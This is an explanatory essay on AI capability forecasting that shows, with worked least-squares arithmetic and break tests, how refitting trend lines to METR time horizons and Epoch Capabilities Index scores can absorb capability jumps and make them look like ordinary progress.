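# How refitting trend models absorbs capability surprises in AI forecasting

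## Trend models and why forecasters refit them

AI forecasters often estimate what the next system will be able to do by fitting a line to past systems' results and extending it. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, tracks the length of software task that a model can finish about half the time. It found that this length had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, but in April 2025 OpenAI's model o3 landed well above that line. A commenter on *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini* put o3 at about 1.5 hours, against 54 minutes for a model less than two months older, and called its distance above the long-term trend statistically significant. By November METR was comparing new models with both the old line and a steeper one, fitted to recent models, in which task length doubled every four months. OpenAI's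 GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fell between the two lines at 2 hours 42 minutes, and METR described it as "an on-trend improvement".

A trend model is a curve fitted to past results and extended forward, with either calendar date or training compute as the predictor. Refitting it means estimating it again with new results included. Forecasters do this routinely and mostly for good reasons. But each refit moves the curve towards the newest AI models' results, so a jump that was obvious when it happened can look like ordinary progress a few months later.

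### What the lines run through

Forecasters fit most AI trend models to one of three kinds of data series: an index that combines many benchmarks, a time horizon like METR's, or the amount of computation used in training.

A single benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks) makes poor material for a long trend, because models can go from failing nearly all of it to passing nearly all of it within a few years, sometimes months. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by placing models and benchmarks on one numerical scale. Epoch AI, a research group that follows trends in the field, publishes a running version called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI builds from 41 benchmarks. The method comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Its core is one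 formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, meaning how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. In Epoch AI's example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 should score about 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

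Nobody observes C, D or α directly, so Epoch estimates them together from models' benchmark scores. Since only α(C − D) enters the formula, one could shift or stretch the whole scale without changing any predicted score. Epoch therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The estimation doesn't use release dates, so if the scores follow a straight line over time, that is a finding, not an assumption of the method. Because Epoch estimates everything together, new results can change the scores of old models.

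METR's time horizon starts from people. METR times skilled professionals on software tasks and then has each AI model attempt the same tasks, typically about eight times each. The suite behind METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) holds about 230 tasks, from one second of human work to more than 20 hours. For each model METR fits a logistic curve of success against task length:

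probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to complete the task, and h and β are specific to each AI model. The probability of success is 50% when t = h, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer, and the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which corresponds to a β of about 1. Both figures measure task length by human completion time, not by how long the AI works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

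In a separate step, Kwa and colleagues took the logarithm of each AI model's horizon and fitted a straight line against release date, log h = a + b × date. This line is the trend model. A straight line in logs means exponential growth in hours, with a doubling time of log 2 divided by b. For models released from 2019 to early 2025, they estimated a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249. METR fits each AI model's curve separately, so adding a new model doesn't change the earlier models' horizons unless METR changes the tasks or the method.

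Estimates of individual models' horizons are imprecise. One of the paper's main authors pointed out on METR's site that the estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 had a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. But the errors are largely correlated, because an unusually easy batch of tasks raises every model's horizon, so the slope of the trend is known more precisely than any single point on it. Estimates are least reliable at the top of the range, and since May 2026 METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

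Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and it can be counted or estimated without a test suite. Forecasters plot its logarithm because it also grows exponentially. Kwa and colleagues cite an early result by Amodei and Hernandez, who found that the compute used in AI training doubled about every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. Forecasters can fit a trend to compute over time, or use compute instead of the date to predict capability.

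### Which models count

Forecasters usually fit trend lines only to models that were state of the art on release. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) defines these as models that scored strictly higher than every earlier model. Small and cheap models come out all the time, and a line that included them would not track the state of the art alone.

This leaves very few points. The dataset that Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026 had scores for more than 200 models. Epoch counted records separately for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and for the rest. It fitted one line to 13 reasoning models and another to 10 non-reasoning models. METR's series has gaps because METR lacks the capacity to measure every notable release. A record-setter on its chart is the best model METR had measured, which may not have been the best model released by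 then.

The record rule also makes the fit slower to show a slowdown than an upward jump, because a model that sets no record does not enter the fit. A jump appears at once, but a slowdown appears only when the next record arrives, late and below the trend line. Claude Fable 5 set the ECI record among these models on 9 June 2026, with 162.5. By late August Epoch's trend line had risen to 165 and no model in the data had passed Fable 5, but the fitted points did not reflect that shortfall. More frequent releases can also look like faster progress, so Epoch repeated its 2026 analysis on mainline numbered releases only and on two daily versions of the record. Its broad conclusions held each time.

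### Residuals, surprises and prediction intervals

The standard way to draw the line is least squares. The forecaster picks the intercept a and slope b that minimize the sum of squared vertical gaps, Σ(y − a − bt)², where y is a model's score and t its release date. Squaring weights large gaps heavily, so one point 4 units off the line adds as much to the sum as sixteen points 1 unit off. On Epoch's September data, this method gives a slope of 14 ECI points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others.

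It is easy to confuse two kinds of gap between a model and a line. A residual is the gap between a model's score and a line fitted with that model included. A surprise is a forecast error, the gap between the score and a line fitted without that model. GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, has an ECI of 161.7. A least-squares line through the eleven reasoning record-setters before it reaches 159.4 on its release date, so the surprise is 2.3 points. Add GPT-5.5 Pro to the fit and the line on that date moves up to 160.0, which leaves a residual of 1.7. The model's score is the same in both calculations. The surprise measures how wrong the forecast was, while the residual measures the distance to a line that the model's own score has already moved. (These are the scores as they stood in September; a forecaster working in April would have had slightly different ones.)

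Whether a 2.3-point gap is large depends on how widely models usually scatter around the trend line. A prediction interval is the range in which the next result should fall, with a stated probability, if the trend continues. It is wider than the uncertainty about the line itself, because individual models would scatter around the line even if it were known exactly. For GPT-5.5 Pro, a standard 90% interval extends about 2.3 points either side of the forecast, before allowing for error in the scores, so the model's result was at the edge of the interval.

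Epoch's published intervals do allow for that error. Epoch resamples the ECI data 500 times, refits the line to each sample, adds the scatter of models around each line, and takes the 5th and 95th percentiles of the combined distribution. The September line's central projection for 12 November 2026 was 168.0, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174.1.

An interval of this kind is calculated as if the same trend will continue, so it leaves out the chance that the trend breaks. METR gave much the same warning about its own extrapolation in November 2025, writing that it could not rule out significant breaks from an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in compute.

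### Calendar trends and scaling laws

A scaling law predicts a model's performance from the resources used to build it, above all training compute, which a line over calendar time ignores. Ho and colleagues write capability as C = k log F + b, where F is training compute, k is how much capability rises as compute multiplies, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To separate k from b, they compared models within each of three generations of Meta's LLaMA, because models in the same generation shared a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. On the paper's original scale, where the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, ten times the compute therefore adds about 0.39 units, or about eight months of frontier progress. Better algorithms added roughly 0.3 units a year at fixed compute, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.5.

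A developer who used ten times the usual compute for the date could produce a model that is eight months ahead of the calendar trend but exactly where the scaling law predicts. That result would be a surprise only under the calendar trend. A calendar trend combines compute growth, algorithmic progress and everything else into a single slope. This is convenient while those inputs grow at their usual pace, but when a model lands off the line, the slope alone doesn't show which input changed. METR's November 2025 assessment relied partly on an assurance from OpenAI that the measured capabilities were consistent with trends in effective training compute. METR had not independently verified this.

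### The case for refitting

With 13 points on the chart, a fourteenth adds useful information. If progress is steady, each new result narrows the uncertainty about the slope, and a recent result narrows it more than most because it lengthens the span of dates. Refitting matters even more if the rate of progress has changed. Ho and colleagues tried fitting a line only to frontier models from before September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, and it slightly underestimated the following year's progress. The error can become large if such a line goes longer without refitting. Epoch's non-reasoning line, extended to June 2026, gives an ECI of about 144, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. That difference is nearly as large as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The comparison is a little unfair because Epoch left reasoning models out of that line on purpose, but a forecaster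 who had stopped updating in 2024 would have been in a similar position.

The time horizon is a fairer test. The commenter who placed o3 above the trend also noted that horizons had lately been doubling every 3.5 months. Starting from o3's 1.5 hours, that rate gives about 10 hours by early February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 came out, while the seven-month rate gives about 4. METR's corrected estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours. The exact figure is unreliable, because METR had enlarged the task suite in the meantime and the estimate drops to about 7 hours counting only the tasks METR keeps private. But even 7 hours is proportionally closer to the 10 hours projected by the faster rate than to the 4 projected by the slower one.

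Refitting can also change a forecast too much, particularly when the forecaster discards older data. In exploratory work, Kwa and colleagues got a doubling time of about six months from models released since 2023, and about three months from the 2024 models alone. They judged that extrapolating from so short a period would not be robust, and built a set of very short tasks to extend the trend back to 2019. Forecasters also have to choose the shape of the curve. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* compares eight shapes by fitting each to the data up to some date, scoring it on later releases, then adding the next observation and repeating. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best on three of the four measures Epoch AI examined. This procedure mirrors how forecasters work, but because it refits every shape, it cannot show how much refitting itself contributes.

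A forecaster who refits sensibly can generally expect a better next forecast than one who doesn't. The new rate also becomes the standard for judging later models. After GPT-5 appeared, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time of METR's horizon at around 135 days for 2025, compared with about 185 days in 2024. Doubling every 135 days multiplies the horizon by 6.5 in a year, while the original 212-day rate multiplies it by 3.3. After a year, a model on the newer line therefore has about twice the horizon that the original line predicts, but its residual from the newer line is zero. METR named both lines when it called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on-trend, so its readers could still see that the earlier trend had been slower. A chart with only the refitted line would not show them that the old line had failed.

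## How one new model moves the fitted line

Suppose eight AI models are released at equal intervals and their scores rise by exactly 2 points each time, from 130 to 144. A least-squares line passes through all eight scores and gives a forecast of 146 for the ninth model. The ninth model scores 151.8, which is 5.8 points above the forecast. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview exceeded a line through eight of the company's earlier models by the same margin in April 2026. When the forecaster refits the line with the ninth model included, its value on that model's release date rises to 148.2, and the gap shrinks to 3.6 points.

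The refit absorbed 2.2 points, or 38%, of the surprise without changing any scores. That percentage depends only on the release dates, so a forecaster could have calculated it before testing the ninth model.

### The absorption formula

Suppose first that the ninth model had scored exactly 146. Refitting would then change nothing, because the old line already minimizes the squared gaps for the first eight models and has no gap at the ninth. Now raise the ninth score by a surprise of e points. The mean score of all n models goes up by e/n. The slope of the line goes up by (t − t̄)e/S, where t is the new model's release date, t̄ is the mean date of all n models, and S is the sum of the squared deviations of the dates from that mean. A least-squares line always passes through the point (mean date, mean score), so its height on date t rises by

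e/n + (t − t̄)²e/S

Dividing by e gives the leverage h, the share of the surprise by which the line moves towards the new point:

h = 1/n + (t − t̄)²/S

residual = (1 − h) × surprise

In the example the dates run from 1 to 9, so t̄ is 5 and S is 60. The leverage is 1/9 + 16/60 = 0.38, so the residual is (1 − 0.38) × 5.8 = 3.6.

*Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, proves the second formula for any least-squares fit, however many predictors it has. It recommends the gap measured without the point as the better guide to forecasting performance, because that gap mimics predicting a new observation, while the ordinary residual makes the fit look too accurate. Leverage always lies between 0 and 1, so the gap can only grow when the forecaster leaves the point out. *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models* (2022) uses the size of that growth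 as a measure of leverage.

The same thing happens with real data. GPT-5.5 Pro's surprise of 2.3 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index shrank to a residual of 1.7 after refitting, so the line absorbed about a quarter of it. For comparison, twelve evenly spaced models would give a leverage of 0.29.

### Why the newest model has so much leverage

A new AI model is always at the end of the date range, so its score can tilt the fitted line as well as raise or lower it. A point in the middle of the range can only raise or lower the line. Carnegie Mellon University's lecture notes *Outliers and Influential Points* (2015) explain this with the slope formula, which weights each score in proportion to its distance from the mean date.

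With nine evenly spaced models, the fifth has a leverage of 0.11 and the ninth has 0.38. The average for a straight line is 2/n, here 0.22. For the newest of n evenly spaced models, the leverage is 2(2n − 1)/(n(n + 1)), which is 0.70 for four models, 0.27 for thirteen and 0.19 for twenty. Leverage is higher still after a long gap between releases, which matters for a series with gaps, such as METR's. If the ninth model had arrived four intervals after the eighth instead of one, its leverage would be 0.59, and the line would absorb most of any surprise.

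As Carnegie Mellon's notes point out, the leverages depend only on the dates, so they would be the same whatever the scores measured.

The 2.2 absorbed points also show up as gaps elsewhere on the chart. The eighth model, which was exactly on the old line, is now 1.8 points below the new line, and the first model is 0.9 points above it. Someone who sees only the refitted chart could easily mistake the eighth model for a mild disappointment.

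### Flexible curves and short windows

The newest point gains leverage if the forecaster drops older models or fits a curve that can bend. The table applies several fits to the same nine models, and its last column shows how far each fit's forecast for the tenth model is from the old line. The tenth model will be 5.8 points above that line if the jump lasts, and on it if the jump was a one-off.

| Fit | Leverage of ninth model | Residual after a 5.8-point surprise | Forecast for tenth model, above old line |
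|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, all nine models | 0.38 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Quadratic, all nine | 0.66 | 2.0 | 5.8 |
| Cubic, all nine | 0.86 | 0.8 | 10.3 |
| Straight line, last five | 0.60 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| Straight line, last three | 0.83 | 1.0 | 7.7 |

The quadratic has only one more parameter than the line, but it leaves barely a third of the surprise. Its forecast for the tenth model is 5.8 points above the old line, so a tenth model that merely held the new level would not be a surprise. For the eleventh model, the forecast is already 8.1 points above the old line. The quadratic also fits the eighth model worst, at 2.2 points below the curve, even though the surprising model is the ninth, which is 2.0 points above it. *Bayesian Analysis on Limiting the Student-t Linear Regression Model* (2020) addresses a related question by working out when the other points still form a group against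 an outlier as the outlier moves away without limit. Such a group lets a reader see which point is the outlier, and a flexible enough curve breaks it up.

Epoch AI compared eight curve shapes, from a straight line to a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a finite date, starting with as few as four or five data points per curve. With five evenly spaced points, the newest has a leverage of 0.60 under a straight line and 0.89 under a quadratic. For shapes such as the hyperbola, leverage also depends on the scores, and the formula is only an approximation. To check whether single models were deciding the result, Epoch dropped each observation in turn and looked at whether a different curve then came out best.

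Epoch AI's current trend for reasoning models shows how unstable a very short window can be. In the scores Epoch published with the trend, the series begins with o1-mini, at 136.6 in September 2024, and o1, at 142.7 in December. A line through two points fits both perfectly, so the newer model has a leverage of 1 and a residual of zero, however surprising its score was. That line rises by 23 points a year and would have put the next record-setter, Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 149.2 in March 2025, but it scored 144.6. With more models in the series, the estimated rate fell to 14 points a year.

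A breakpoint, the date at which a trend model may change its slope, can leave only a short window of data for fitting the later slope, even in a long series. *Over eight months of progress in two* compares two of Anthropic's estimates of the speed-up that came with Mythos Preview. Progress became 1.86 times as fast with the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast with it one model later, at Opus 4.6. The rates before the breakpoint are almost equal, 15.5 and 15.7 points a year, so nearly all of the difference comes from the few models after the breakpoint.

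Keeping the whole history isn't always best. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) treats the choice of window as a trade-off. Data from before a break bias the forecast but also reduce its variance, so using some of them can be optimal even when the break is real. Variance is a serious problem for trend models with a dozen points, so I expect longer windows to be better more often than they are in economics, where series are longer.

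### Forecast errors after the jump

A forecaster can't tell from the ninth model alone what kind of change has happened. A lasting jump, a faster rate of progress and a fluke can all begin with the same surprise, but they lead to different errors as the forecaster keeps refitting. The Economics Observatory, a British site that explains economic research, describes the first two as standard causes of forecast failure: a "location shift", in which the average level of a series changes unexpectedly, and a trend that gradually departs from its previous growth rate.

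The next table gives the surprise for each model. Before each release, the forecaster fits a straight line to all earlier models. In the level-shift column, every model from the ninth onwards is 5.8 points above the old line, while in the outlier column only the ninth is. In the last column, progress after the eighth model is s points per model faster, so the ninth model is s points above the old line, the tenth is 2s above it, and so on.

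| Model | Lasting level shift | One-off outlier | Slope change of s per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9th | 5.8 | 5.8 | 1.0s |
| 10th | 3.2 | −2.6 | 1.6s |
| 11th | 1.5 | −1.9 | 1.9s |
| 12th | 0.4 | −1.5 | 2.0s |
| 13th | −0.4 | −1.1 | 2.1s |

After a lasting level shift, the surprise almost vanishes within three more models, although against the original line it would still be 5.8 for each model. The refitted line has reached the new level by getting steeper. After the twelfth model its slope is 2.65 points per model, while the true rate is still 2, so the forecasts begin to overshoot. The errors for the next three models are −0.9, −1.3 and −1.5, and they reach −2.1 by the twenty-third. A forecaster who had forgotten the jump could easily mistake this for a slowdown, even though progress has continued at its old rate.

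How soon the sign changes depends on the length of the history. If m evenly spaced models came before a jump of J points and k models at the new level are already in the fit, the next error is

J × m(m − 1 − 2k) / ((m + k)(m + k − 1))

The error turns negative once k exceeds (m − 1)/2, which takes four new models after a history of eight and ten after a history of twenty. Fitting only the last five models gives errors of 5.8, 1.2, −1.7, −2.9, −2.3 and then 0. This fit overshoots sooner and further than a fit to the full history, but its error returns to 0 once the last of the old models drops out of the window.

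If the ninth model is a one-off outlier, the forecast error changes sign with the tenth. The tenth model is back on the old line, but the refitted forecast is 2.6 points too high because the fit includes the ninth. As later results are added, the outlier affects the fit less and the errors shrink.

After a slope change, the errors stay positive. With s equal to 1, the true rate rises from 2 points per model to 3, and the errors grow from 1.0 to about 2.2 before slowly declining. They don't return to 1.0 until the fiftieth model in the series. Refitting helps, since by the thirteenth model the original line would be 5 points too low and the refitted line is only 2.1 too low. But the estimated slope stays below the true rate because the fit still includes older models from the slower period.

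Airbnb's *How we knew COVID was over* describes a similar problem in a business forecast. During the pandemic, the timing of cancellations shifted in a way the company had never seen, and its model learned the new pattern. When behaviour returned to normal, each refit showed no obvious problem, but the forecasts kept missing in the same direction until someone investigated. Airbnb concludes that "refitting only chases" a turn that the model's structure can't predict.

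### The jump also inflates the noise

To estimate the normal scatter of models around the line, forecasters divide the sum of squared residuals by n − 2 and take the square root. The 2 allows for the intercept and the slope. If the fit includes the new model, a jump makes the estimate larger, because it adds (1 − h) × surprise² to the sum of squared residuals.

Suppose instead that the first eight models scatter around the same line with an estimated standard deviation of 1 point, rather than lying exactly on it. The ninth model again lands 5.8 points above the forecast. Refitting the line to all nine models nearly doubles the estimated standard deviation, to 1.96 points.

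A standardised residual divides the residual by this estimate times √(1 − h), because a point with high leverage normally ends up closer to the line. Its square works out as

(n − 2) × (1 − h)surprise² / (old sum of squared residuals + (1 − h)surprise²)

The fraction can't exceed 1, so the standardised residual can't exceed √(n − 2), however large the jump. For nine models the limit is 2.65. A common rule of thumb treats values above 3 as outliers, so with eleven or fewer models no result could count as an outlier under that rule.

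The alternative is to estimate the scatter without the new model. Many textbooks call the result a studentised residual, though the names vary. It equals the surprise divided by the standard error that the forecaster would have attached to the forecast in advance, so it is the same comparison that a prediction interval makes. The two measures respond very differently to larger jumps:

| Surprise | Standardised residual (new model included) | Studentised residual (new model left out) |
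|---|---|---|
| 5.8 | 2.33 | 4.6 |
| 11.6 | 2.56 | 9.2 |
| 58 | 2.64 | 46 |

With normally distributed scatter, a studentised residual of 4.6 or more in either direction would occur by chance about four times in a thousand. Penn State's *Studentized Residuals* gives a more extreme example with only four points. A line fitted to three of them predicts 16.1 for the fourth, whose actual value is 2.1. The studentised residual is −19.8, but the standardised residual is only −1.41, at its size limit of √2. In another Penn State example, with 21 points, an outlier barely moves the line but substantially inflates the estimated noise. A forecaster can therefore miss a jump because it inflates the noise estimate, even when its leverage is low.

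The inflated estimate widens the prediction intervals for later forecasts. Before the ninth model, the 90% interval extended 2.5 points either side of the forecast. For the tenth, it extends 4.6 points. If the jump lasts, the tenth model's score is 3.2 points from its forecast, outside the earlier interval but inside the new one. A jump would tend to widen Epoch's published intervals for the same reason.

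Leaving out one model at a time works less well once several models share the new level. Statisticians call this masking, and *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) reviews decades of work on it. In the example, a line fitted without the ninth model misses it by 5.8 points at first. With only the ninth left out, the gap shrinks to 3.6 after the tenth model arrives and to 2.8 after the eleventh, because the later models raise the line. Epoch's check on its curve comparison has the same limitation where it drops single releases. For its daily series, Epoch drops contiguous blocks of 10% of the data, which can remove neighbouring results together.

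### Does refitting hide discontinuities?

The argument that it does has four premises:

1. A new model lands well above the trend because capabilities really jumped.
2. Refitting shrinks the visible gap, and if the jump lasts, the surprises for later models soon fall close to zero.
3. Refitting also raises the estimated noise, so the remaining gap looks less unusual.
4. People judge whether progress is unusual by comparing the newest models with the current line.

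If all four premises hold, people will conclude that progress has been normal when it wasn't. The two premises about refitting follow from the arithmetic above, at least for a straight line fitted by least squares to a short series.

The premise that capabilities really jumped needs evidence from outside the trend model. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in how hard they are for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's logarithmic chart. In the 2-to-30-minute range, a fairly small improvement could put a model far above the line.

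The premise about what people habitually compare isn't always true. Nguyen and Fithian recount that METR added models to its chart one at a time until May 2026, and a chart updated this way doesn't by itself preserve the forecast that each model beat. But when METR compared GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with two trend lines, readers could see that the rate had changed.

The main reply to the argument is that refitting moves the information into the slope, so nothing is lost. *Linear Model and Extensions* gives an updating formula, due to Gauss, that makes this precise. The new coefficients equal the old ones plus the surprise multiplied by a factor that depends only on the dates. In the example, that factor is 4/60 for the slope, so the surprise of 5.8 raises the slope from 2 to about 2.39. Anyone who has both slopes can recover the surprise exactly by dividing the increase by 4/60.

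But this requires knowing the old slope. A forecaster who knows only the new slope couldn't distinguish between very different histories. For example, one jump of 5.8 points at the ninth model gives a fitted slope of 2.39. If there is no jump, but the true rate rises from 2 to 3 points per model after the eighth, the fitted slope after five more models is 2.38.

The individual scores hold more information than the slope does. Four models after a lasting jump, the eighth model is 2.9 points below the refitted line and the ninth is 2.2 above it. A plot of all the residuals therefore still shows a step of about 5 points between them, and breakpoint tests can formally check for such steps. So the reply holds for someone who examines the whole series or keeps the earlier fits. It also holds reasonably well when the rate of progress has changed, because the slope should then reflect the change,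 even if it does so slowly.

Refitting fails for a lasting level shift when people look only at the latest line and the newest model. The fit has then treated part of the shift as a change in slope, and the resulting error is largest in long-range forecasts. After the twelfth model, the refitted line misses the next result by only 0.4 points and seems to have recovered. Extended ten models ahead, it is 6.2 points too high. The original line, last updated after the eighth model, would be 5.8 points too low.

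## Telling a one-off outlier, a lasting jump and faster growth apart

Refitting misleads most after a lasting jump, so a forecaster needs to recognise one. A genuine discontinuity is a jump in capability that exceeds what an established trend and its usual scatter allow, and that persists in later models. A forecaster can check the jump's size as soon as a model has a score, but must wait for more models to see whether it lasts.

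### Jumps measured in years

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, searched the history of technology for discontinuities, partly to judge how likely one is in AI. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a jump by how many years early it arrived. In its example, a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year, and five years later a new invention reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the five years that passed leaves a discontinuity of 95 years. Because elapsed time is subtracted, a century of stagnation followed by a century's worth of progress in one step doesn't count as a discontinuity.

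AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) covers 38 trends. The group calls a jump substantial if it equals at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and large if it equals at least a hundred. It calls a jump robust if a researcher judged that it clearly departed from a well-established trend. Twenty of the trends had at least one substantial jump, and ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust. The group had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these frequencies are closer to an upper bound than an estimate. Neither of the two AI cases had a substantial jump. These were the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018 and AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest.

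Ten years of progress is a very high threshold for a jump in a field that moves this fast. At the current rate of 14 ECI points a year, a ten-year jump would be 140 points, but the weakest and strongest models in Epoch AI's September data are only 108 points apart. The measure is still useful for AI if forecasters express jumps in months of progress instead of years.

How early a model seems depends heavily on which past rate the forecaster uses. In September 2024 OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, beat the ECI record by 6.6 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had held that record for twelve weeks. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the record rose by an average of 3 points a year, and at that rate o1-mini was two years early. But nearly all of that rise came after Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. At the rate since then, 11.4 points a year, o1-mini was only four months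 early.

AI Impacts leaves this choice to researchers' judgement, with a rule of thumb for apparent accelerations. After a single jump they keep the old rate, and after two in a row they start a new, faster trend at the third point.

Whether an advance counts as a jump also depends on the shape of the curve used for the trend. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships jumped more than ten years ahead of the trend eleven times if one expects linear or exponential growth, but never if one expects hyperbolic growth. The SS Great Eastern, an enormous civilian ship, was about 400 years ahead of the exponential trend but 11 or 13 years ahead of the hyperbolic one.

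### How many later models it takes

AI Impacts' measure gives the size of a jump at one moment. A statistical model of a break also describes what happens next:

score = a + bt + J × A + s × (t − T) × A

Here T is the breakpoint, and A is 0 before it and 1 from then on. J is the size of a level shift, and s is the change in slope. A one-off outlier needs a different term, which is 1 for a single AI model and 0 for all the others. An outlier, a level shift and a slope change can all explain the first surprising model equally well. Forecasters can tell them apart only from later models, by whether the forecast errors fade, change sign or persist.

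The table shows how precisely a forecaster can estimate a jump or a change in rate as more models arrive after the break. It again assumes eight evenly spaced models that scatter around a line with a standard deviation of 1 point.

| Models since the break | Standard error of the jump, if the rate is unchanged | Standard error of the change in rate, if there may also be a jump |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.27 | no estimate possible |
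| 2 | 1.10 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.07 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 1.07 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 1.07 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 1.01 | 0.22 |

If the surprise was large, one more model is enough to rule out an outlier. After a surprise of 5.8 points, the tenth model's expected score is about 5.8 points higher if the jump is lasting than if the surprise was an outlier. The forecast of that score from the first eight models has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the two cases are easy to tell apart.

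Faster growth takes longer to establish. Suppose the rate rises from 2 to 3 points per model. The change reaches two standard errors only with the fourth model, and a forecaster needs five models for an 80% chance of detecting it. Reasoning models have set ECI records every 53 days on average, so the fifth model would arrive about seven months after the first.

Small jumps are even harder to identify. The standard error of the jump barely falls between the second new model and the eighth, because a slightly steeper line through all the points can fit the data almost as well as a step. A jump of 1.5 points would still be doubtful after eight new models.

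Outliers are harder to spot when the data include only record-setting models. If the ninth model scores 151.8 and later ones return to the old trend line, the tenth and eleventh score 148 and 150. Neither sets a record, so under the usual rule both are left out of the fit, and the negative forecast errors that would have exposed the outlier never appear. The next point on the chart is the twelfth model at 152, and the main clue that the ninth was an outlier is the wait between those two records.

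### Break tests and false alarms

The Chow test, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960, asks whether two separate lines fit much better than one. Let R₁ be the sum of squared residuals around a single line, and R₂ the total around two lines, one for each side of a chosen date. For n models,

F = ((R₁ − R₂) / 2) / (R₂ / (n − 4))

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so F measures whether the improvement is larger than chance would explain. In Epoch's September data, 18 models from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 set an overall record. With a break at o1-mini, R₁ is 167 and R₂ is 19, which gives an F of about 53. The usual 5% threshold is 3.7. (The test assumes independent errors of equal size, which ECI scores don't quite have.)

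Fitting a second trend line requires at least two new models. For a single new model, Chow proposed a forecast version of the test, which compares the surprise with the scatter of earlier models around the trend. Its statistic is the square of the studentised residual, so the test adds no information beyond a prediction interval.

The threshold of 3.7 is valid only if the forecaster chose the date without looking at the scores. Trying every date and reporting the best one means running many tests and keeping the most favourable result. For example, in a long series whose average never changes, a test for a change in the average at one date fixed in advance has a 5% threshold of 3.84. The largest test statistic over all dates in the middle 70% of that series exceeds 3.84 about a third of the time. The econometrician Donald Andrews calculated thresholds that allow for the search, and the correct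 one for this example is about 8.7.

Trend lines and short series need their own thresholds, which a forecaster can find by simulation. The forecaster generates thousands of series with a steady trend, the real release dates and the usual scatter, finds the best break in each, and counts how often that break improves the fit as much as the best break in the real data did.

Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the approach to several breaks at unknown dates. For each number of breaks, their procedure finds the dates that minimize the total squared residuals. Searching for another break improves the fit somewhat even when there isn't one, so the procedure tests whether each added break improves it by more than that. It also gives confidence intervals for the dates. Economists usually apply it to series with a hundred or more observations. An AI forecaster with 18 models and at least five per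 segment could fit at most two breaks.

Search methods also avoid break dates near either end of the series, because a second segment containing only the newest model would fit it perfectly, whatever its score. So these methods can't detect a jump in the newest model, which is usually the one people are asking about.

### Epoch's estimates of the acceleration

For its first estimate, which used data up to December 2025, Epoch AI extended the ECI back to December 2021 and fitted a line with one bend to the 17 models that had set records. It tried 5,000 dates for the bend, and 8 April 2024 fitted best. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 afterwards, a slope ratio of 1.85. The 90% interval for the ratio ran from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024. The same method applied to METR's time horizons gave a 40% acceleration in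 October 2024.

Epoch made some allowance for the search by counting the date of the bend as an extra parameter when it compared the fits on AIC and BIC, two measures that penalise every added parameter. The bent line scored better on both, with odds of 13.5 on AIC and 5.7 on BIC. In 2,000 resampled datasets, it scored better 90% of the time on AIC and about 80% on BIC.

But those datasets came from the real scores, so they show how stable the finding is, not how often a steady series would produce one like it. Epoch's AIC values imply that adding the bend reduced the squared residuals by about 42%. If the bend's date had been fixed in advance, that would give an F of about 10, against a threshold of 4.6. Searching for the date raises the threshold by an amount Epoch didn't calculate, so the evidence is good but weaker than the F value suggests.

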